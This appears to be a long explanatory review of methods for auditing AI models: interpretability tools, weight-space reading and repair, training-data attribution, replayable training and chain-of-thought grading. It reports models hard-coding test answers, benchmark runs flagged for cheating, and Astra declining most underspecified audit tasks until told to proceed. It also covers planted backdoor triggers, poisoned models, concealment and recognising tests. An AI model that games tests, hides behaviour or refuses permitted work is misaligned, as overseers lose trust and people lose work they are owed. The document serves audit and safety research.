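Those models were easier to audit because their training included written descriptions of their behaviour, which they repeated more readily even after learning to conceal that behaviour. Asking such a model to continue a piece of text also resembles the way it was trained. The harder group learned from conversations, which demonstrate a behaviour without naming it. The benefits model learned from decisions, so it is probably closer to the harder group, although nobody trained it to conceal anything.

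Useful evidence from a tool did not always improve the investigator's results. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With a model trained to oppose AI regulation, the same tool raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, while two black-box tools raised it to 15.

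### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Planting a flaw in a model may change its activations in ways that ordinary training does not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so their models may be easier to audit than models that acquired their flaws naturally.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the way a quirk is planted affects how easily internal tools can find it. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk and the tool. The quirk was often hardest to find when they had mixed it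 into a stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards. It was usually much harder still to find when a second model had learned it from the first model's answers, roughly as the benefits model learned from the clerks' answers. The study's models had only about a billion weights, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

Deliberately planting a flaw in a model can also make the flaw harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Training on bare yes-or-no answers had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation. The researchers retrained them on pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage. Results from the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

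Their experiments with medical questions are closer to the benefits office example. They trained models to let one detail about a patient affect the answer, for example by choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI investigator audit 163 of them. Internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding a bias about age. For a model trained only on the medical cases, comparing its activations with the original model's produced almost no words related to the bias. Biases were not always easier to see in models that training had damaged less. Models that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more of the racial bias, but those that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less of the bias about women.

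In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for surprising behaviour in models' answers to real users, rather than for planted flaws, and then edit the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs called "max" and "min", which were not the limits of its output. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

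The researchers then asked another model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. This second model could read the conversation and use activation oracles, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for both models under study, and when other companies' models made the predictions. Several of the researchers had helped develop the tools, which makes the negative result more convincing.

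A planted quirk may often appear in the activations as a subject that nothing in the prompt explains, such as a secret word, so an investigator can find it by looking for whatever does not belong. In one code example, by contrast, "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, and the investigator needed to know that they caused the error. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included a cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a model's behaviour.

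The 30-day rule is like the code example. The gap is already in the claim, so an auditor would learn little from also finding it in the activations. She would learn more, with less work, by comparing the model's decisions on claims with gaps of 29 and 31 days.

Karvonen and colleagues admit that their test is artificial, since anyone who can query a model can make the edit and see the result. They also let the tools read activations but not change them, which rules out methods such as steering. Better tools might find causes in the activations, or researchers may need to examine the weights.

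Other researchers want to keep planted flaws but make them more realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model has kept its general abilities and still writes naturally, and averaging its weights with the original model's to undo some of the damage:

new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × weight after planting

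In one of their models with an age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while the model's medical accuracy moved back towards that of the original model. They warn that these checks only approximate realism, and that researchers could pass them without making a model more realistic.

### Audits of released models

Developers have started to examine the internals of models they plan to release. In its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features, and attribution graphs, which estimate how features affect a particular answer.

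An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had paired a translated question with an answer in the original language, and later found such examples. The tool therefore helped them trace a naturally occurring fault to its source. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was essential. They reported that Claude Opus could guess the explanation for this case, and for three others from the same paper, when given only a description of the behaviour.

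Internal tools may be more useful for finding out whether a model treats a situation as a test, since queries cannot settle this if the model does not mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to 50 randomly chosen points in each of Opus 4.6's responses. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts contained signs that the model recognised a test, and in 7 of those 10 it never mentioned this in writing. The tool flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally reduced these signs.

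The percentages do not measure how strongly the model "believes" it is in a test. In one blackmail evaluation, the tool detected suspicion of being tested less often than the model stated it. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers' published assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 also use tools that examine the model's internals for questions with no known answer, mostly with warnings about how far to trust the results.

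## Can an auditor read and rewrite a network's weights directly?

In November 2026, researchers claimed that a general language model can read another network's weights as plain text, describe what the network does, and correct it by writing new weights. If so, an auditor could give the benefits model's weights to a language model and ask which rules they contain, without running the benefits model.

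Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues published the claim on 2 November in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They gave GPT-6 Astra instructions in ordinary language. Older techniques such as rank-one model editing also change selected weights, but follow a fixed procedure that researchers designed.

### What Astra did with and without tools

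The post describes eight experiments that gave Astra very different amounts of help. In some, it had only the weights, printed in its prompt. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which repeats some of the work with Claude, reports that Astra correctly named the game that each of four networks played. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) adds that, in a single reply, Astra repaired a simulated car's driving network by changing 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights.

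The result that attracted the most attention came from an experiment in which Astra could run Python code and test Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights, on practice problems. Qwen often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Astra traced the repetition to two layers and changed 131,072 weights there, or 0.016% of the total. The share of Qwen's answers that reached the limit then fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

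The session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. The magazine also explained that Qwen had mostly gained the ability to finish its answers and had not learned new mathematics. The same approach did not significantly improve another small model, Gemma 3 270M.

Matthew Honnibal objected on his blog that the post described both kinds of experiment as reading weights "natively". By his count, only three of the eight used raw weights alone, and every experiment on a language model used Python. One of the language-model experiments shows why this matters to an auditor. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that Astra could not tell from the weights which of two models had been trained to agree with its user. It succeeded once it could inspect which words each model drew on while processing text.

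### How a rule can be visible in the weights

Many small networks consist of units that each do this calculation:

output = the larger of 0 and (b + w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input + …)

Suppose a very small benefits network has a unit with a weight of 0.1 on the length of the gap in days, weights near zero on everything else, and a constant b of −3. The sum is 0.1 × gap − 3, which rises above zero when the gap exceeds 30 days. An auditor can find this limit by dividing 3 by 0.1. If no unit had a sizeable weight on the gap, she could conclude that the network ignores gaps. Interpreting the weights gets much harder when hundreds of units each contribute a little to the answer.

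### An audit of radiotherapy networks

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested whether a language model could audit networks by this kind of reading. Their networks screened requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. Under a written protocol, a request had to go to a physicist if any of four rules applied:

- The dose wanted across the tumour area was higher than the maximum allowed anywhere in it.
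- Too much of the jawbone lay inside that area to stay under its own limit.
- The limit for the spinal cord was lower than the patient's anatomy allowed.
- The request named a structure that was missing from the patient's file.

All other requests went to automated planning. The main networks had 433 parameters, meaning weights and constants together, and the largest had 4,801.

The researchers planted flaws through the training data. In the data for 12 networks, one rule applied only when another did, so a network could ignore the first rule and still get every training case right. The benefits model that checks addresses instead of gaps has the same shortcut problem. Three more networks learned a spinal-cord threshold that was wrong by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The last three had a hidden trigger that sent requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the tumour area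 was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights of one network at a time, with no tools or data. It had to report whether the network followed the protocol, describe any departure, and return the smallest edit that would fix it. Nusrat and Nusrat then tested each claim and edit on about 420,000 requests.

| Planted flaw | Networks in which Claude found it | Parameters changed in each repair |
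|---|---|---|
| One rule ignored | 12 of 12 | 1 to 53 |
| Threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, and its edits removed the flaw in all 16. The median repair changed three parameters. Fourteen of the repairs introduced no new errors on the test requests, and the other two introduced 2 and 18.

Claude did worse on sound networks. Of five that followed the protocol almost perfectly, it cleared two without being forced to answer. When it ran out of time on a third, the researchers demanded a verdict. Claude cleared the network but called this "a tentative reading of the weights, not a checked result". On the fourth, it was also forced to give a verdict and reported a flaw that did not exist, and its edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter interrupted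 several of these audits, which may have made the results worse.

Four early networks also had an accidental flaw. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, they sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Claude found the planted flaw in each of these networks but did not report the accidental one.

Several repairs were also dangerous because Claude had written weights of 100,000 or more into the networks. When Nusrat and Nusrat ran these networks in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that makes networks faster, the numbers usually became too large for the format. Most of the affected networks then sent every request to automated planning, including all those a physicist should have seen. A hospital would have to test a repair in the same arithmetic it uses in practice.

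### Cheaper ways to find the same flaws

Claude's answers drew on the weights as well as the protocol. When Nusrat and Nusrat removed the weights from the prompt, Claude picked the jawbone rule every time and predicted the wrong kind of error. But a short calculation, which picked out the rule whose inputs had the weakest weights, identified the ignored rule in every network that had one. A second calculation, like the division of 3 by 0.1 above, found all three shifted thresholds. The researchers chose these calculations knowing what kinds of flaw they had planted.

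They also gave Claude black-box access to eight flawed networks, with up to 150 test requests for each. Claude found the flaw in all five networks that had an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, and in one of the three with a trigger, within about three minutes each. A program that compared every network's decisions with the protocol separated all 18 flawed networks from the healthy ones in less than a second. This required someone to have written the protocol as code. A benefits office could do the same for a simple statute but not for a vague one.

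Ordinary fine-tuning repaired all 18 networks in seconds, including those with triggers. However, it changed nearly every parameter, whereas a physicist could read and check an edit to three parameters. Nusrat and Nusrat consider being able to check the edit the main advantage of Claude's repairs.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the effect of seeing the weights from that of being able to calculate. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted an unusual relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk of death that rose when a laboratory value passed a threshold. Astra either had the weights in its prompt or used a tool that ran calculations on the network.

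| Number of weights | Planted relationships found without tools | Found with the calculation tool |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 12 of 12 |

With the tool, Astra did as well when it could see only the network's predictions as when it also had the weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship. In all six attempts, it also found a group of patients whose deaths the training data had under-recorded, women farmers over 65. So a supplier could keep its weights secret and still allow a routine audit of this kind, if it let the auditor send enough queries.

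The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. With one-sentence instructions, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks without tools, usually because it considered the question underspecified. After Liu and Yang told it to choose a sensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24.

Astra was worst at repairs, which require the weights. When asked to raise one group's risk score by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged, it raised every patient's score by 0.8. That keeps the largest error for any one patient as small as possible, but it is useless as a repair.

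### Scores on a wider set of tasks

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, built a benchmark of 42 tasks, on networks from about 2,000 weights to 7 billion. It scores each attempt from 0 to 1:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × computing used)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that the language model achieved, or its accuracy if the task is only to read a network. Damage is how much the edit lowers the network's performance on other tests. Each of the last two quantities is a share of a fixed budget. If an edit achieves 60% of the possible gain, lowers performance on other tests by 10 percentage points and uses half of each budget, it scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.43.

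| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a network | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) | 0.187 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing a network from zeros | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compressing a network | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

The third row matters most for deciding whether a model can be repaired at all. Some tasks asked for an edit that would require knowledge the network had never learned, and the language model was supposed to refuse these. Others asked for an edit that was difficult but possible. All three Claude models that Marasini and colleagues tested scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would achieve. If the benefits office asked such a model to make its system apply a new statute, the model might confidently edit the weights when only retraining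 could work.

The scores may be too low. The benchmark automatically gives zero to any run flagged for suspected cheating, such as secretly training the network, and nobody had yet reviewed the 39 flagged runs out of 312. For half the tasks, the solution used to prove the task possible also relied on access that the language models did not have.

### Reading, recognition and search

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated parts of the original work in three days at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. So both models were using information in the weights, but most of it was in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board. A person can see much the same pattern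 by plotting the sizes of those weights as a heatmap.

The team then trained networks on games that were not in the original experiment. For one in which the player whacks moles, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but got the rule for what to do there wrong, which is the part an auditor needs. Its output described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

They also gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million weights each and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training. When the researchers had added it afterwards, Astra was right in 7 of 10, a score that could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the gibberish.

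Ahmed suspected that language models fill gaps in their reading of a network's weights with memories of well-known datasets. He gave Claude the weights of a network that sorted small pictures from the public CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Claude recognised the dataset and noticed that the network's outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude still found the two groups but named the classes as if they were in their usual order, so every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook an almost perfect classifier of satellite images for one that recognised animals. Most of these tests were run only once.

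A successful edit does not show that an auditor can read a network's weights, because a language model can find one by trial and error. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space Without Gradient*, damaged five language models and let another model choose repairs from a fixed set. Average performance rose from 24.89% to 71.25%, but a simple script choosing from the same set reached the same figure. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny edits found by ordinary training methods also stop Qwen's repetition. Other critics argued that Qwen's gain in mathematics depended on a weak starting setting and shrank sharply under different ones.

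### The case for the method

Supporters can answer that most of the rival methods had a head start in finding the right place to look, which is often most of an auditor's work. Nusrat and Nusrat's calculations worked because the pair knew which flaws to look for, while Claude had to choose its own checks and also wrote the repair. *Tree-Ising* (2026) describes a way of repairing Qwen without a language model, but the method's designers worked it out from the published logs of Astra's session. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), standard procedures matched a language model's edits only after being given the locations or settings the model had found.

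Some evidence also suggests that the models do more than recognise familiar patterns. Liu and Yang rearranged the units of two small networks and reversed some of their signs, which changed every weight but not what the networks computed. Astra still found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths. Oksanen tested edited networks on a real tractor. Astra and Claude Fable adapted a steering network with 253 parameters to the tractor's slow steering, and the tractor drove without anyone having to intervene. However, they were allowed 25 simulated test runs, and Fable's repairs without simulation succeeded only occasionally.

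The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom Goworek and colleagues cite, thought the results showed a model that was surprisingly good at traditional interpretability research, with nothing mysterious about it. That would still be useful, since much of this research is repetitive inspection that people rarely have time for.

### From 433 parameters to billions

All of these findings come from preprints and blog posts that were days or weeks old in mid-November 2026. The most detailed successes without tools are on networks of a few hundred parameters, and Astra was unreliable at 3,457 parameters. Even the language models that Astra edited with tools are thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. The benefits model has billions of weights and takes only text, with no inputs labelled "gap" or "number of addresses".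 Nusrat and Nusrat also cite proofs that someone can hide a trigger so well that no practical inspection of the weights would reveal it.

If most networks are sound, false alarms would be a serious problem whatever the networks' size. Suppose an auditor examines 100 networks, of which 5 are flawed, and detects flaws as often as Claude did on the radiotherapy networks (16 of 18). She would find four or five of the flawed networks. If she also wrongly accused one sound network in five, she would raise 19 false alarms, so about four in five of her accusations would be wrong. Claude has been tested on only five sound networks, which is far too few to establish that false-alarm rate.

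Nusrat and Nusrat recommend ignoring any verdict the auditor gives only because its time has run out. In their study, this would have removed the false alarm but left three of the five sound networks without clearance. They also recommend testing every edit against the protocol before using it, which would have caught the edit that made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

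## Can a decision be traced to the data, rule or person behind it?

Suppose that in March the benefits model refused a claim with a 45-day gap, and the applicant appeals. An audit may already have found that the model tends to refuse such claims. She also wants to know whether the gap decided her own claim, which of the old files led the model to count such gaps, and who chose those files. The office would need different records and tests to answer each question.

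### Five kinds of evidence

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, distinguishes five kinds of evidence about an automated decision. For the refused claim, they would be:

| Kind of evidence | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful record | The log shows the file, the model and the answer as they were in March | Why the model refused |
| Description of the policy | A short list of rules sums up the model's past decisions | Whether the list holds for new claims |
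| Agreement in behaviour | Two models give the same answers to new claims | Whether they have the same reasons |
| Provenance | The refusal came from a particular rule or model | Whether that rule is a good one |
| Causal explanation | A shorter gap would have changed the answer | Where the model learned to count gaps |

Liu tested whether one kind of evidence can replace another. Eight small neural networks learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. A program then checked the records by repeating more than 1.1 million moves in the simulator, and every move gave the recorded result. Liu also summarised each network's behaviour as a list of rules, such as pushing left when the pole leans a certain way at a certain speed.

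On average, two networks shared 56% of the rules in their combined lists, and the two that Liu compared most closely had no conflicting rules. But when Liu gave those two networks 10,000 new situations, they pushed the same way only 51.4% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. An auditor with only the lists would probably have expected much more agreement.

Liu also merged the eight lists into one controller and could trace its decisions to particular rules and networks. The merged controller averaged 206 out of a possible 500, while four of the original networks scored 500. These are toy problems studied by one researcher. The rules also sorted all situations into only 256 types, which may explain some of the mismatch.

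### What if one file had been left out?

The most direct way to connect a decision to a training file is to remove the file, retrain the model and see whether the decision changes. Testing each of 50,000 files this way requires 50,000 rounds of training. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces these functions to statistics in the 1970s and a 2017 paper that adapted them to neural networks.

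Take a model with a single weight, w, that multiplies the gap in weeks by w to get a score for how doubtful a claim is. It learns from three old files, with gaps of 3, 4 and 5 weeks, to which a clerk gave scores of 3, 4 and 10. The penalty for each file is:

½ × (clerk's score − w × gap)²

The total penalty is smallest when w is 1.5, so a new claim with a gap of 6 weeks scores 9. The auditor wants to know how much of that score is due to the third file, where the clerk was unusually harsh.

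At w = 1.5, the slopes of the three penalties are 4.5, 8 and −12.5. They add up to zero, because training has reached the lowest point. Without the third file, the remaining slopes add up to 12.5, so the total penalty would fall if w fell. How far w should fall depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as w changes. The curvature of each penalty here is the square of the gap, and the total is 9 + 16 + 25 = 50. The estimate is:

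change in w ≈ slope of the removed file's penalty / total curvature = −12.5 / 50 = −0.25

| File left out | Estimated w | w after retraining | Estimated score of the new claim | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks, score 3 | 1.59 | 1.61 | 9.54 | 9.66 |
| 4 weeks, score 4 | 1.66 | 1.74 | 9.96 | 10.41 |
| 5 weeks, score 10 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 7.50 | 6.00 |

The estimate correctly identifies the third file as the most influential but gives only half its real effect, because it divides by the curvature of all three files. The two files left after removing the third have a curvature of 25, and dividing by that gives the exact effect, −0.5. Using the total curvature saves a lot of work because the computer can calculate it once and reuse it for every file, and one file among 50,000 normally adds very little to it.

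A neural network has many weights. The slope becomes a gradient, a list with one slope for each weight, and the curvature becomes a table called the Hessian (H), with an entry for every pair of weights. The general formula is:

effect of removing an example ≈ (gradient of the output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the example's penalty)

Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, is equivalent to dividing by the curvature. Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of the output gives the change in the answer. The ᵀ means that these two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up. In the example, the gradient of the output is the new claim's gap of 6 weeks, so the formula gives 6 × 1/50 × (−12.5) = −1.5, which lowers the score from 9 to 7.5.

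### Influence in language models

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The simplest method, GradSim, leaves the Hessian out and only checks whether the two gradients point in similar directions. TrackStar estimates the Hessian from the gradients. K-FAC builds a rough Hessian for each layer from two much smaller tables.

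The formula also assumes that training ended at the lowest point, but developers usually stop earlier. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies another source of error. The estimate starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from the beginning and may produce a different model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore uses influence to measure how the trained model responds when one sentence counts for more, not to predict what retraining would do.

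In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately several methods estimate the effect of training data on a model's predictions. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small language model, 400 times on different parts of a dataset, and compared the real changes in its predictions with each method's estimates. The rank correlation between the two was 0.18 for TrackStar, 0.26 for a refined version of K-FAC and 0.39 for SOURCE, where 1 would mean that a method put all the changes in the right order.

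A fourth method, MAGIC, reached 0.98. It works backwards through every training step to calculate how each example affected the result, so it needs the intermediate states of the training run. An outsider with only the finished weights cannot use it. The benefits office could use it for its own fine-tuning, but not for the earlier training of the model it started from.

According to *MAGIC* (2025), its method predicts how one specific model would change, while earlier methods predict the average change across models trained in a certain way. This suits an appeal, because the refusal came from one specific model. It is less suitable for showing that a file has a bad effect in general. *Small edits, large models* (2026) warns that a document's score depends on the order of the documents in training, so the result of a single training run can mislead.

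### Do the methods find the right examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on examples whose effect they had confirmed. They trained one model on a large collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of each method's ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed.

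The share was as high as 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% for sentences like "The boy hurt himself", which an ordinary keyword search found without error. For facts, it was at most 35%. When the researchers looked for the source of a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, about two-thirds of the top sentences from one method mentioned only one of the two names.

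Some of these apparent errors may be real influences, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself". The researchers used small models and trained each one only once. They warn that relying on influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When 50 documents taught each fact, it found less than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents that were worded like the question reduced its success almost to zero. Keyword search did well throughout, because the right documents contained the function's unusual name.

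The methods struggled partly because they averaged over whole documents, when only a few words in each contained the fact. The usual penalty makes this worse because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At a probability of 0.99, it is only 1% of the gradient of a penalty based on the odds. Yu and colleagues switched to the odds-based penalty and counted only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. In one test, the share of correct documents rose from 1% to 100%.

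The 30-day rule would be hard to trace with any of these methods. The model learned it from thousands of files, so removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Each file's influence would therefore be close to zero, even though together the files are the whole cause. A keyword search would not find them either, because they share no unusual word. An auditor would learn more by removing all the refusals with long gaps and retraining the model once, but she would first have to suspect that the gap mattered.

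### Finding the same words in the training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's training data for exact copies of phrases in its answer. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all their training data. The largest model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion words or parts of words.

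The tool can search this much text because its developers indexed it in advance. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the computer can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For each starting point in the answer, the tool finds the longest phrase that also appears in the data. It keeps the phrases least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 words of the answer, and shows up to ten source documents for each. This takes 4.5 seconds on average.

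OLMoTrace does not estimate what a model would have written if a document had been left out of its training data, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the phrase from other documents or put it together from common words. If the benefits model's letter contained "residence not proven", the tool would find thousands of old letters with the same words, but none would mention 30 days.

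Small changes in wording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a code snippet broke long matches into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. Exact matching is still useful for checking whether a model copied a passage, and anyone can verify the result by reading the matched document.

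### Running a decision again

If the office can rerun the refused claim under the same conditions, a reviewer can check that the log is accurate. She can then shorten the gap to 29 days, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes, which would be evidence about this particular decision.

Thinking Machines found that rounding can change a model's answer from one run to the next, even at temperature 0. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran the same multiplications on a graphics processor and an ordinary one, and between 0.04% and 0.2% of the results differed.

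When Xia and colleagues fixed the order of the arithmetic, they could repeat 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and match every number exactly, but only with the same type of processor and the same software. Fixing the order slowed training by 13% to 77%, depending on the model and the length of the texts. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result in any order, but in their tests some numbers became too large for the format.

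To rerun the refused claim, a reviewer would need:

- the exact weights, including any fine-tuning
- the whole input, with the office's standing instructions and any documents that the software added to the file
- the temperature and other settings and, if the software drew the answer at random, the number that started the random sequence
- the software version and type of processor
- a fixed order of arithmetic, or a record of the requests that the server handled together.

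An office that buys its model from a supplier may control only its own part of the input. If a rerun lacks part of the input and gives a different answer, the log may still be genuine. The reviewer can then ask for the probability that the model assigns to the logged answer. A probability of 0.4 would be consistent with the log, while one in a billion would suggest that somebody had changed the log, the input or the model.

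### Checking how a contractor trained the model

Data attribution assumes that the auditor has the real training data. If a contractor did the fine-tuning, it may have skipped steps to save money, used different settings or invented its records. Repeating the whole job would expose this but could cost as much as the original training, so ReplayAudit repeats only a sample of it.

The method depends on commitments made with hashes, which are short numbers that a program can compute from any record. If anyone changes the record, its hash changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find another record with the same hash. During training, the contractor computes a hash for every step and regularly saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the training run's state. Each hash depends on the one before, so the contractor can't secretly rewrite an early step.

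After the last step, the contractor hands over a seal that fixes all the hashes. A random draw determines which steps to check only after this handover. The contractor then opens the records for those steps. For each one, the auditor starts from the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results.

A checkpoint has to contain more than the weights, because the size of each adjustment also depends on running averages of earlier gradients, the step-size schedule, and the random numbers and position in the data at that moment. If any of these is missing, even an honest contractor's training might not replay correctly.

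The chance of catching a cheat depends on the size of the sample. If 5 of 200 steps are false and the auditor picks 10 at random, her chance of picking at least one false step is:

1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 × 186/196) = 23%

She would have to pick 74 steps for a 90% chance. ReplayAudit therefore takes most of its sample from steps where the reported error or the change in the weights is unusual. The contractor supplies these figures and may falsify them, so the method also draws some steps at random from the others.

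Xia and colleagues tried the system on a 100-step training run with three planted frauds. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth. The contractor had reported that the weights did not change at that step, but the replay showed that they did. The auditor stopped there, after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. It found the other two frauds only in separate tests, where the researchers told it which steps to check.

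They also measured how much time the targeted sample saves. When the contractor had used four times the agreed step size at five points, the auditor needed to check 12 steps instead of 37 for a 90% chance of picking a false one, which cut the time by 49%. Skipped updates did not look unusual, so targeting made the audit 38% longer, with 46 steps to check. The researchers worked out these sample sizes by using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor would not have.

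The auditor sees the checkpoints and training data for every step she repeats. In the benefits office, this means she would read applicants' files and the supplier would have to show her its weights. A successful audit also doesn't show whether the data were good. A contractor who honestly trained the model on the clerks' old decisions would pass, and the model would still refuse people with a 45-day gap.

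### Proofs that keep the data private

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him. His friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. He becomes convinced that the colours differ, but still does not know which ball is red.

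A contractor could similarly prove that the agreed procedure, applied to data with a certain hash, produced the delivered weights. The auditor would not see the data or the weights. Xia and colleagues cite two such systems for fine-tuning, VeriLoRA and VFT, and say that producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. Other systems prove the calculation behind a single answer, one layer of the network at a time. The benefits office might use one of these to prove that the model it had registered produced the refusal, while the supplier kept the weights secret.

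ReplayAudit does not yet have a private version. According to Xia and colleagues, a private version would need a proof that covers the whole calculation, including the rounding, and connects it to the sealed records and the agreed data, since a correct proof of some other calculation would be worthless. This would be a very large task, because their non-private checker already tests 424,014 conditions for one training step of a tiny two-layer network. Even a perfect proof would give the applicant only a faithful record and the origin of her refusal, not the reason for it.

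### Tracing an error in training

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had partly failed to keep training pressure off its models' chains of thought. During some reward-based training, the language models that graded another model's work could read its chain of thought as well as its answer.

OpenAI accidentally graded some of its models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). The AI safety organisation Redwood Research saw a draft of OpenAI's account a week before publishing its assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, OpenAI found the error by building a program that detects this kind of grading and running it on past training, so it must have kept records of what its graders received. The records also let OpenAI work out which models the error had affected and how often. The faulty grader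 had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks.

OpenAI then looked for damage and found no measurable difference between the scores graders gave with and without the chain of thought. Its measure of how much the reasoning reveals about a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got about the same result, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

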